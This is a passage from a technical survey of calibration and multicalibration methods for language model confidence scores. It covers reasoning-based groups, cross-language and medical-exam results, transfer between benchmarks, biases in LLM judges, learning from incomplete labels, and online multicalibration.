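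Length is the least dependable of the four features across models. *U-Space* (2026) finds that the median wrong answer has 1.33 to 4.79 times as much reasoning as the median right one on four benchmarks, though the two groups overlap considerably. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) finds that the pattern varies by model. On a set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy falls from 93.3% for fairly short reasoning to 44.4% for the longest tenth, while unusually long reasoning does not indicate failure for Qwen3. The thresholds therefore must be relearned for each model, and probably for each kind of question.

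### Why IGHB worked this time

IGHB beat HB on all four benchmarks, even with topic groups alone, after losing to it throughout the main comparison of 2024.

More data does not explain this, at least on MMLU. The benchmark has about 14,000 test questions, and Fedorova and colleagues kept 4,126 of them for evaluation. That leaves at most about 9,900 for forming groups, calibration and validation together. They do not state how many they used for calibration, but the 2024 split of 80% would have given about 11,200 for calibration alone.

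The size of the reasoning groups helps, but it cannot fully explain why IGHB beat HB, because IGHB also beat HB with the small topic groups. With 5,000 labels and ten evenly filled bins, the group for several plausible answers would have about 225 labels per bin, compared with about 20 for an average MMLU topic.

A more likely cause is the way the procedure stops. The 2026 study set aside validation data, which the 2024 version of IGHB did not have. Fedorova and colleagues describe the linear correction as the main difference between their IGLB and IGHB, which suggests that both had the other safeguards of the 2024 IGLB. In the earlier results, IGHB also seemed to have often stopped too soon because its tolerance was loose, and validation data allows a tighter tolerance without much risk. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

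### Reasoning text that does not match the computation

One objection to drawing groups from the written reasoning is that it may not be how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give and justify the same answer to two questions that logically require different ones. It also describes reasoning steps that contradict the final answer. Models trained to reason at length do better but still have these problems. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

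Fedorova and colleagues reply that their method needs only a statistical relationship between the text and the errors. "I am not sure" might be only a habit of phrase, but the group of answers that follow it is useful if they are wrong more often than their scores imply. If a model began to mask uncertainty with unusually confident language, a new question could test for that language instead. They add that the scores are never used as a training signal, so the method gives the model no incentive to change what it writes.

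This reply is convincing for a fixed model. The harder problem is that the relationship may not last. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. A high probability for the answer's tokens was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off, but of a wrong answer with reasoning on. The reversal shows how easily a correction learned in one setting could do harm in another, although token probability is not a property of the reasoning text. A developer would need fresh labels after any change to the model or its reasoning settings. The argument about incentives also holds only if nobody uses the scores to select training data.

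### Unsafe responses

Fedorova and colleagues also used the method to predict the probability that a response is unsafe. They used BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses with human safety labels, and their test set had 4,680 examples. Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether each response was safe but did not write the responses, so the reasoning groups are based on its reasoning about safety rather than the thinking behind the response.

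Gemma4-31B answered the original ten questions and five new ones about safety. Two of the new questions were whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the response could cause harm and whether the reasoning distinguishes discussing a harmful activity from helping with it.

| Groups | Brier score | Mean topic error | Worst-topic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
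| Topics and ten questions | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Topics and fifteen questions | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |

The original ten questions barely improved on the topic groups alone. The five new ones lowered the Brier score by a further 0.004, so the questions probably have to suit the task. But the worst-topic error rose from 0.062 to 0.106, which raises the typical gap in that topic from 0.25 to 0.33. This increase is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it may be due to chance. In a safety filter, one badly scored topic can matter more than a small average gain, so developers have reason to identify that topic before adding the questions.

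Reasoning groups could not replace topic groups here. With all fifteen questions and no topic groups, the Brier score was 0.108 and the worst-topic error was 0.177. The published comparison does not include HB, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 0.166 to 0.107 plain calibration would have achieved without groups.

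## When calibration without groups is enough: broad comparisons and deployed systems

The studies discussed so far each proposed or adapted a method for language model answers, and such studies tend to cover settings where the method helps. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) instead compares existing methods on nine datasets. Five are tables of about 11,000 to 196,000 records, such as census answers or mortgage applications. Two are image collections and two are text collections. Each dataset has roughly 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as black women or married people over 60, each with at least 0.5% of the data.

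All nine tasks are yes-or-no classification. The two text tasks are to predict whether an online comment is toxic and whether a product review is positive. The score is the probability of the label, so no task involves judging an answer that a model has written.

The comparison covers six standard model types on the tables and five larger neural networks, with up to about 90 million parameters, on images and text. The multicalibration methods are the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which uses the same loop as IGHB, and a newer family based on two-player games. The plain methods are Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Temperature scaling divides the model's log-scores by a single number $T$, so a $T$ above 1 makes the scores less extreme. Isotonic regression adjusts the scores using the best-fitting curve that never decreases. Hansen and colleagues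 ran multicalibration algorithms over 40,000 times on the tables and 1,700 times on images and text.

### How often groups helped

Their main measure is the calibration error in the worst group. This error is the average absolute gap between score and outcome, smoothed over neighbouring scores instead of computed in bins.

The tables cover 30 combinations of dataset and model type. The better of the two multicalibration methods had a lower worst-group error than the best plain method in 24 of them, but by more than 0.01 in only 12. Even those 12 overstate the benefit, because in nine of them the original algorithm gives the same results to three decimals for several different starting models. This happens when the search over settings reserves all the data for calibration and leaves none to train a model. Every score then starts at 0.5, and the algorithm can only move it towards the averages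 of the groups. On the census data, this reduced the worst-group error for a support vector machine to 0.063, against 0.117 for the best plain method. But accuracy fell from 78.4% to 61.5%, compared with 58.9% for always answering "no".

The remaining three cases are real improvements, all from the two largest tables and from simple models (logistic regression and naive Bayes) that combine features in a fixed way. For small neural networks and random forests, Hansen and colleagues found little or no gain on most tables. These models learn directly from the outcome the score is meant to predict, and their inputs include attributes such as age and race, so training already removes most of the error within groups.

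The choice of groups can change this result. Hansen and colleagues repeated the experiments with a second list of groups, which for mortgage applications included loan type and whether there was a second applicant. The original algorithm then cut the worst-group error of logistic regression from 0.168 to 0.026 and raised its accuracy from 82.7% to 86.2%. The best plain method cut the error only to 0.079 and lowered accuracy to 75.4%.

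Groups helped more consistently on images and text, as these worst-group errors show:

| Task | Model | No correction | Best plain method | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in a tissue image | Vision transformer | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Tumour in a tissue image | DenseNet-121 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| Hair colour in a photograph | Vision transformer | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
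| Hair colour in a photograph | ResNet-50 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| Toxic comment | DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Positive review | ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0.047 |

The original algorithm beat the best plain method in five of the six cases, even though the plain method was chosen after the results were known. The exception is one of the two text tasks, where isotonic regression did better. With only two text tasks and opposite results on them, the study provides little evidence about text in particular.

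The amount of data probably explains part of the difference from the tables. Holding back 20% or 40% of the training data here gave Hansen and colleagues about 24,000 to 109,000 labelled examples for calibration. In the short-answer experiments of Detommaso and colleagues, all of MMLU could supply only about 11,000.

### The cost of data and tuning

Labels held back for calibration can't be used to train the model. For a neural network on the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group error by holding back 40% of the training data, but accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower than when they held back 10%, the most accurate setting. When they trained and calibrated on the same data, it did little harm on the mortgage data but often raised the worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.1 on records of credit card debt.

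This drawback is smaller for language model answers, because the developer usually starts from a finished model and labelling 5,000 of its answers takes nothing away from its training. But the developer could instead use those labels to train a classifier that predicts correctness, or keep them to test the final scores.

Multicalibration also requires tuning. The game-based family needed at least 15 different settings to get its best results on the 30 table experiments, and many settings made the scores worse than no correction. One search over settings took one to two hours on 100,000 examples. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling have no settings to tune, so Hansen and colleagues recommend running a plain method first and checking whether the worst-group error is already acceptable.

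### MCGrad: boosted trees that find the groups

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty with these algorithms to the way they round scores to a grid at every step. Researchers at Meta avoid the grid by using decision trees. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *MCGrad*. The user supplies features, such as age and country, instead of a list of groups:

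1. Convert the current score to log-odds, and fit a series of small decision trees to the errors that remain. The trees can split on any feature and on the current score.
2. Add the output of the trees to the log-odds. Multiply the sum by a fitted number, usually close to 1, because tree fitting deliberately makes corrections too small.
3. Convert the result to a probability, treat it as the current score, and return to step 1.
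4. Stop when a round no longer lowers the loss on validation data, and refit that number of rounds on all the data.

Each leaf of a tree is a set such as "users under 30 with a score below 0.2", which combines a group with a range of scores. The fit minimises the same loss as GCULR, so it pushes the average error in such sets towards zero. Unlike GCULR, it can therefore correct errors that cancel out within a group. One round is not enough because each round changes the scores and so moves cases between score ranges. On four of the larger public datasets, the best number of rounds was between 20 and 35.

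MCGrad has two safeguards that limit overfitting. If the first round does not help on validation data, it returns the original scores. By default, it also requires each leaf to contain at least 160 examples. With 5,000 labelled answers, a topic that makes up 1% of the questions has about 50 examples, so MCGrad could not correct it separately.

Tax and colleagues tested the method on 11 public tables with about 11,000 to 3.2 million rows, always starting from logistic regression. They used the measure of Guy and colleagues, which compares each group's error with its sampling noise. The table shows the average reduction in that measure, first over a very large set of groups built from all the features, and then over the short lists of groups that Hansen and colleagues had used:

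| Method | All features | Short lists |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The original algorithm received the short lists as input, and MCGrad did not. The gain also depends strongly on the amount of data. It was 3% on the smallest table and 93% on one with 3.2 million rows. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because the same error is easier to distinguish from noise in a larger dataset.

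Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Hansen and colleagues also found real gains for logistic regression on their two largest tables. Six of the tables in the MCGrad study have more than 600,000 rows, at least three times as many as the largest table in the earlier comparison. Neither study tested small neural networks on tables of that size, so it is unknown whether more data would reveal group errors in them too.

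### Results from deployed models

Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions per second. Tax and colleagues report results for 147 of these models on two internal platforms.

Live A/B tests on the first platform compared MCGrad with Platt scaling on 27 models that already used Platt scaling. The MCGrad version did significantly better on 24 of them and replaced the old one. This is strong evidence, because the comparison was with plain calibration on real traffic. The Brier score improved modestly on the three models with available figures, from 0.0117 to 0.0116, from 0.0642 to 0.0632 and from 0.0394 to 0.0365. Ranking improved more. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores pick out the positive cases, rose by between 1% and 33% on four models. Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so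 this gain must come from the features, which MCGrad uses, in effect, to add a second prediction model on top of the first.

On the second platform, the baseline was models with no added calibration. The usual calibration error fell for 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%. Plain calibration might have achieved much of this. But the error rose by 8% or more for the worst tenth of the models, and by 26% or more for the worst tenth in a later round of 65 models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these failures and found that most came from mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as using training and test sets from different populations. Validation data drawn from the training population cannot reveal that kind of problem.

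The deployed models are product prediction systems, not language models that answer questions. Tax and colleagues name advertising, content ranking and moderation as typical uses of calibrated scores. In advertising, a user's click or purchase supplies a label with almost no extra work, whereas someone has to check a language model's answer. The deployment therefore shows that multicalibration scales when labels are abundant, not that it works for language model answers. Tax and colleagues did not test the method on text, although they suggest that embeddings could serve as features. They also do not report calibration error by group for the deployed models, so the production evidence covers only overall performance.

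MCGrad's speed would matter less for language models. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm. Both are negligible next to the time a language model takes to write an answer.

### Confidence in different languages

Whether language models need groups depends on how much their errors differ between kinds of question. Language is a useful case because the groups are large and software can recognise them automatically. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on more than 100 languages. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the score was the probability of the chosen option. The table shows the average absolute gap between score and accuracy, in percentage points, on a version of MMLU that human translators had put into 14 other languages:

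| Model | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

The difference is large for LLaMA3 and almost absent for Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages. A developer therefore cannot assume that a grouping that matters for one model will matter for another. LLaMA3's error in Yoruba was only 8.2 points, because its accuracy was close to chance (27.4% on questions with four options) and its confidence was similarly low.

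Zhou and colleagues then compared corrections that ignore the language with corrections for each language. They measured the error within each language and averaged the results:

| Correction | LLaMA3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 24.4 |
| One temperature for all languages | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| One isotonic regression for all languages | 20.2 | 9.2 |
| Scores from several layers, one isotonic regression for all languages | 9.6 | 7.7 |
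| Layers and isotonic regression chosen for each language | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Aya is overconfident in every language, so a shared correction removes much of its error. LLaMA3 is well calibrated in English but underconfident on average in the other languages, and a shared temperature makes its calibration slightly worse. A single isotonic regression should make LLaMA3's scores roughly right across all languages combined. An average error of 20 points within languages means that scores too high in some languages offset scores too low in others.

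The last two rows also use a different raw score. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the usual score comes from the last one. Zhou and colleagues found that somewhat earlier layers gave better calibrated scores in most languages other than English, and averaged the probabilities from several of them. For LLaMA3, using this average with a shared correction reduced the error from 20.2 to 9.6. No run applies a separate correction for each language to the usual score, so the results do not show how much grouping by language would reduce the error on its own.

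The smaller error did not always mean better confidence scores overall. For LLaMA3, replacing the shared correction (fourth row) with a separate one for each language (fifth row) worsened the Brier score from 0.199 to 0.205. The confidence scores matched the accuracy in each language more closely but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Separate temperatures gave a Brier score of 0.197, so isotonic regression may have had too few labels for each language.

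The gap between languages also appeared when LLaMA3 wrote its own answers. On factual questions, the average error of four kinds of raw score was 17.6 points in English and 35.4 in other languages. On mathematics problems, the True/False score had an error of 11.0 points in English and 12.6 in other languages, while inverse perplexity had errors of 18.9 and 42.9. A better raw score can remove most of a difference that would otherwise have to be corrected using groups.

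### Medical questions in English and Arabic

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and the Arabic-oriented Jais, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. The last column shows how well the margin between the model's top two options separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

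| Model and language | Accuracy | Error before scaling | Temperature | Error after scaling | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.388 | 8.7 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.487 | 10.9 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.244 | 3.4 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.308 | 5.7 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

Temperature scaling removed 82% to 93% of the error, but Mariya fitted a separate temperature for each model and language, so this is already calibration by group, with language as the group. The temperatures differ enough to change scores noticeably. If an English answer from Qwen should have a score of 0.80 and the other three options are equally likely, the Arabic temperature would give it about 0.71. The study does not report results for a shared temperature, so we don't know how much error ignoring language would add. The two sets of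 questions also differ in subject and difficulty, so Mariya does not attribute the differences to language itself.

After scaling, 98% of Jais's Arabic scores fell into two narrow bins centred near 0.27 and 0.33, close to the accuracy of guessing. Like the near-constant scores on MathQA, these scores are well calibrated but almost uninformative. Answering only the 20% of questions with the largest margins lowered Jais's error rate in Arabic from 69.2% to 54.3%. The same rule lowered Qwen's error rate in English from 43.9% to 9.8%.

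Differences between medical subjects remained within each language. Mariya used conformal prediction to build sets of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. Qwen's sets met that target overall, but they contained the right answer for only 78% of Arabic surgery questions. With 128 surgery questions, that shortfall is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even for the worst of many subjects. A single correction for each language would not fix that problem.

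### When each finding applies

Plain calibration is enough when a model's scores err in the same direction and by similar amounts across groups. This is likely when the model was trained to predict the outcome that its score estimates and its inputs reveal the groups, as with most of the neural networks trained on tabular data. It can also be approximately true of a language model that is overconfident across groups, such as Aya.

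Raw confidence scores from language models do not meet the first of these conditions, because the models' usual training does not teach them to predict whether their own answers are correct. The scores need at least plain calibration, which also produced most of the improvement in the 2024 short-answer experiments. Groups are worth adding if, after plain calibration, scores on held-out answers are still too high for some groups and too low for others, by more than sampling noise can explain. LLaMA3's scores across languages are a clear example.

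Which method is practical then depends on the number of labels. With a few thousand labelled answers, a developer can fit a separate shift or temperature for each of a handful of large groups, such as the main languages of a product. Searching for groups automatically, as MCGrad does, had little effect on tables of 11,000 and 30,000 rows, and most sets of labelled answers are no larger than that. If the scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, as with Jais, correcting them by language will not make them useful. The developer then needs a better raw score, or groups that differ in accuracy among answers with the same score.

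## Transfer to new domains, the supply of labels and the size of models tested

A correction learned on one kind of question can make the scores worse on another. Fedorova and colleagues tested this by moving corrections between their four benchmarks, which gives twelve directions. One benchmark supplied the topic clusters and the labelled answers for IGHB. They then froze the clusters and corrections and scored held-out answers to another benchmark's questions. The answering model, Qwen3-8B, and its True/False score stayed the same. These are the Brier scores:

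| Learned on | Used on | Raw score | HB | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU | 0.2329 | 0.1418 | 0.1416 | 0.1177 | 0.1187 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU | 0.2329 | 0.1950 | 0.1854 | 0.1284 | 0.1303 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.2329 | 0.4385 | 0.4322 | 0.2399 | 0.2688 |
| MMLU | MMLU-Pro | 0.3591 | 0.1872 | 0.1714 | 0.1473 | 0.1465 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.3591 | 0.2553 | 0.2459 | 0.1637 | 0.1684 |
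| PopQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.3591 | 0.4613 | 0.4586 | 0.3231 | 0.3371 |
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.2940 | 0.2590 | 0.2721 | 0.1835 | 0.1896 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.2940 | 0.2466 | 0.2449 | 0.1736 | 0.1758 |
| PopQA | TriviaQA | 0.2940 | 0.3189 | 0.2708 | 0.2082 | 0.2118 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.3822 | 0.4635 | 0.4680 | 0.2447 | 0.2591 |
| MMLU-Pro | PopQA | 0.3822 | 0.4373 | 0.3655 | 0.2030 | 0.2042 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.3822 | 0.2422 | 0.2195 | 0.1589 | 0.1693 |

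Reasoning groups learned on MMLU-Pro give a Brier score of 0.1177 on MMLU, close to the 0.1127 from reasoning groups learned on MMLU itself. Corrections learned on PopQA make the Brier score on MMLU worse. Topic groups raise it from 0.2329 without correction to 0.4322, and reasoning groups alone raise it slightly, to 0.2399. Across all twelve transfer directions, HB was worse than the raw score in five, topic groups in three, and reasoning groups only from PopQA to MMLU.

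The main cause is probably the difference in accuracy between the benchmarks. Qwen3-8B answered 21% of PopQA questions and 83% of MMLU questions correctly, so a correction learned on PopQA pushes scores far down. If every MMLU answer were scored 0.211, PopQA's accuracy, the Brier score would be $0.833\times0.167+(0.211-0.833)^2=0.526$. HB's 0.4385 is a little better because its scores still vary. The same calculation with MMLU-Pro's accuracy, 0.754, gives 0.145, and HB's actual result was 0.142.

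Fedorova and colleagues suggest a different cause, that the old topics may not represent the new questions well. This can't explain why HB fails, since HB uses no topics, but it probably worsens the results of methods that do. The membership rule measures only how well each cluster fits a question relative to the other clusters, so it assigns an algebra question to some PopQA cluster even if the question resembles none of them. Topic groups learned on MMLU did worse than HB on both TriviaQA and PopQA.

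The ten questions about the reasoning text mean the same on every benchmark, which helps them transfer. Their answers also reflect some of the change in difficulty between benchmarks. If easier questions lead to fewer expressions of doubt, fewer answers get the low scores associated with doubt. Combining reasoning and topic groups beat topic groups alone in all twelve transfer directions, but reasoning groups alone beat the combination in eleven. Topic groups lowered the Brier score within a benchmark but usually raised it after transfer to another.

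In seven of the twelve directions, transferred reasoning groups had a lower Brier score than HB fitted to the new benchmark's own labels, but their mean calibration error over topics was lower in only two. The transferred scores separate right answers from wrong ones well, but they are often too high or too low overall. A small labelled sample from the new domain would reveal this. With 200 answers, the standard error of the share of correct answers is at most 0.035, so a change from 21% to 83% would be obvious. Fedorova and colleagues did not test whether using such a sample to adjust the overall level of the scores would be enough.

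### Adapting scores without new labels

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, adapt a score to a new domain using only unlabelled questions. They first train a probe on labelled answers from the old domain. The probe is a small model that predicts whether an answer is correct, using richer inputs than the score. They then run the probe on answers from the new domain and fit a non-decreasing curve that maps the raw score to the probe's predictions. After that, the software needs only the raw score and the curve.

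The curve can still be accurate when the probe is wrong about individual answers, as long as the probe's errors average to zero at each score level. If the probe's estimates are 0.08 too high everywhere, the curve will also be 0.08 too high, and adding unlabelled questions won't correct it.

With 500 labelled answers from the old domain and 500 unlabelled questions from the new one, the method lowered squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with isotonic regression fitted to the old labels. These results cover two models with 3 billion parameters each, tested under changes of difficulty, task and subject. Using the probe's predictions directly did better in all six settings. In a further test with harder mathematics problems, the method lowered Llama's error by 0.0055 but did not improve Qwen's, and Llama's error on the pre-algebra problems rose by 0.0046. The method fits one curve for all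 answers, so it does not ensure calibration within groups.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method that also calibrates without correctness labels. When the language of the questions changed, the method's average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But a variant based on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred between sets of mathematics problems.

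### Where labels come from

Detommaso and colleagues assume a "modestly sized calibration dataset" with yes-or-no labels, and note that human evaluators could produce one for any definition of a good answer. In the studies of multicalibrated confidence described so far, researchers did not pay people to label the calibration sets. They used cheaper substitutes, each with its own errors.

An answer key works well for multiple-choice questions because software only has to compare letters. Fedorova and colleagues used exact matching for short written answers, which is riskier. If the model words its answers more freely on some topics, it will appear less accurate on those topics than it is.

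Word overlap, which Detommaso and colleagues used for TriviaQA, is more tolerant but less consistent. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that the common overlap measures often conflict with one another and with judgements by language models. A researcher can improve a method's rank by picking a favourable measure. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) traces part of the problem to answer length, which affects both labelling errors and some confidence scores. Those scores therefore look better or worse than they are.

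The second paper recommends using a language model as the judge, because its labels agreed better with human ones. It also warns against using the same model for both the labels and the score, since the same error may lead the model to give a false claim a high score and label it correct.

Human labels have errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that checking a judge against human labels measures its agreement with the annotator, which equals its accuracy only if the annotator is always right.

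### When a judge's errors differ between groups

Calibrating by group can give worse results than calibrating without groups if the judge is more lenient in some groups than in others. Suppose half the answers are about chemistry and half about law, all have a score of 0.75, and 75% are correct in each subject, so the scores need no correction. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers in both subjects, but it also accepts 30% of the wrong answers in chemistry and 70% in law, where an invented case can look convincing.

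| Subject | Truly correct | Labelled correct | Score after HB | Score after group calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 75% | $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.3=75\%$ | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Law | 75% | $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.7=85\%$ | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Group calibration gives accurate scores in chemistry but scores that are 0.10 too high in law. HB's scores are 0.05 too high in both subjects, so its mean squared gap is half as large (0.0025 against 0.005). In a test with the same judge, however, the grouped scores would look perfect and HB's would appear to be off by 0.05 in each subject.

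A judge with the same error rates in every group can still distort scores by different amounts if accuracy differs between groups. The chemistry judge's errors cancel out when 75% of answers are correct. In a group where only 20% are correct, the same judge would label $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3=42\%$ as correct, so the group with the lowest accuracy would get the most inflated scores.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which uses the chemistry judge's error rates as its example, corrects for them with a sample of human labels. Let $r$ be the share that the judge labels correct, $s$ the share of correct answers it accepts and $a$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. The true share correct is then

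$$q=\frac{r-a}{s-a}.$$

For law this gives $(0.85-0.7)/(0.9-0.7)=0.75$, which is the correct value. With the value of $a$ from chemistry it gives 0.92, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.85. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparisons between models, since a correction may fit one model better than another.

A developer therefore needs human labels in each group, and possibly at each score level. With 50 wrong law answers, the standard error of $a$ is 0.065. This gives the corrected share a standard error of about 0.08, almost as large as the error the correction is meant to remove.

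The judge itself can be multicalibrated. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats known biases of judges as groups. Its judge compares two answers and gives a confidence that the first is better. A bias is a gap between that confidence and the rate at which people prefer the first answer, within a group and a range of confidence. The same idea could apply to a judge of correctness rather than preference.

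### Learning from incomplete labels

In May 2026, Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, showed how to estimate and correct group errors without a full set of labels. One of their settings needs only a sample of positive cases, a sample of unlabelled cases and the overall share of positives, $\pi$. For confidence scores, the positives would be answers that someone has confirmed as correct. Bayes' rule then gives the share correct in any cell, meaning any combination of group and score level:

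$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{cell})=\pi\,\frac{\Pr(\text{cell}\mid\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{cell})}.$$

Suppose 70% of all answers are correct, and law answers with a score of 0.8 make up 14% of the unlabelled sample but 12% of the answers confirmed correct. We can then calculate the share of these law answers that are correct without labelling any answers as wrong. The share is $0.7\times0.12/0.14=0.6$, so the score of 0.8 is too high.

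The method relies mainly on two assumptions, that the overall share $\pi$ is known and that the confirmed answers are a random sample of all correct ones. If the true share is 60% instead of 70%, the estimate for the law answers should be 0.51. If users mostly confirm answers to easy questions, answers on hard topics will look less accurate than they are.

The other two settings are harder to match to language model answers. One uses two unlabelled collections with known but different shares of correct answers, and requires that correct answers be alike across the two collections and that wrong answers be alike too. The other uses only correct answers, each with a known probability of being correct, which is close to what a confidence score is meant to provide.

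Futami and Ishida tested all three settings on four tabular datasets, a collection of face photographs and a collection of online comments. They had full labels for all the data and hid some labels to create the incomplete versions. In the first two settings, their estimates of multicalibration error were mostly close to those from full labels. Estimates in the third were less accurate because another fitted model had to supply the probabilities. Correcting models with incomplete labels often reduced the error, even for models trained on full labels, though simple Platt scaling was a strong baseline. They did not test answers written by a language model.

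### Online multicalibration

All the methods above learn from a fixed collection, whereas online multicalibration keeps learning as it is used. Fedorova and colleagues suggest it for cases where questions arrive over time and no collection exists yet. In each round, the algorithm receives a question and its groups, outputs a score, and then receives a label for whether the answer was correct. The guarantee does not require new questions to resemble old ones. It holds even if an adversary picks each outcome, provided that the algorithm draws its score at random and the adversary cannot see the draw.

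*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that refines its score levels as data arrive. The algorithm starts with one interval from 0 to 1 and uses its midpoint as the score. It splits an interval of width $w$ after using it about $1/w^2$ times, up to a logarithmic factor, because rounding then starts to cause more error than noise.

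After $T$ rounds, the total error in the worst group is at most of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The average error per round therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, which is 0.1 after 1,000 answers and 0.01 after a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Learning is faster on easier data. Without groups, if the share of correct answers is constant within each of $J$ periods, the average error over $T$ answers is of order $\sqrt{J/T}$. A product whose model changes nine times in a million answers has $J=10$, which gives an average error of about 0.003. This average covers the whole run, so the scores can still be wrong for some time after each change.

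*Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026), by the same team, extends the theory to more than two outcomes and gives next-token prediction as an example. That example concerns the probabilities of words, not the probability that an answer is correct.

No one appears to have published a test of online multicalibration on language model answers. The closest work is a simpler online method in *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026), which Armstrong distinguishes from multicalibration. It divides each model's stated confidence into three ranges and tracks recent accuracy and average confidence in each. If recent answers in the top range have an average stated confidence of 90% but only 60% are right, the method multiplies new scores in that range by about two thirds. The ranges don't overlap, and the method doesn't group answers by topic.

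Armstrong tested how nine models' confidence scores adapted when the type of question changed. When the questions moved from simple programming tasks (HumanEval) to harder ones (BigCodeBench), the average gap between score and accuracy was 67 percentage points for raw confidence, 15 with an online version of Platt scaling and 13 with the method. When they moved from science to business, the method reduced the gap from 19 points to 3.

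These results depend on feedback for every answer. When only the most confident model's answer received a label, the gap on BigCodeBench rose by 30 to 34 points. Programming tasks come with tests that supply labels automatically. For most other questions, a product would rely on users for labels, and they may miss some errors and may report errors more often than they confirm correct answers.

### Models and tasks tested so far

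The four main studies of groups for language model answers used small models by current standards:

| Study | Models that wrote or chose answers | Data | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detommaso and colleagues | Four, from 0.25 to 13 billion parameters | Six sets of short-answer questions | Embedding clusters, or annotations from 23 categories |
| Manggala and colleagues | Versions of Mistral and Gemma | Five sets of 4,835 to 20,320 questions | Separate regions, such as 128 at depth 7 |
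| Liu and Wu | Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct | Biographies of 8,541 people, with 206,620 and 297,714 claims | 77 overlapping groups |
| Fedorova and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Four question sets, with 2,938 to 4,126 test answers each | 27 to 42 topics and 10 reasoning groups |

None of these studies tested a frontier model, so the size of the gains on such models is unknown. A more accurate model also leaves fewer wrong answers in a labelled sample. If 95% of answers are correct, 100 labelled answers in a cell include about five wrong ones. The standard error of the share correct is then only about 2 percentage points, but that is nearly half of the 5% error rate that a user cares about.

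The four studies also leave out long conversations and agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Armstrong likewise excludes planning, interaction between models and confidence that depends on earlier steps. Calibrated scores for single steps would not be enough for an agent. If each of 20 steps has a score of 0.95 and their errors are independent, the chance that all are right is $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$. If an early mistake causes later ones, errors are concentrated in fewer tasks, and the chance that all steps are right is higher. The step scores do not show which case applies, so the whole task needs its own score and its own labels.

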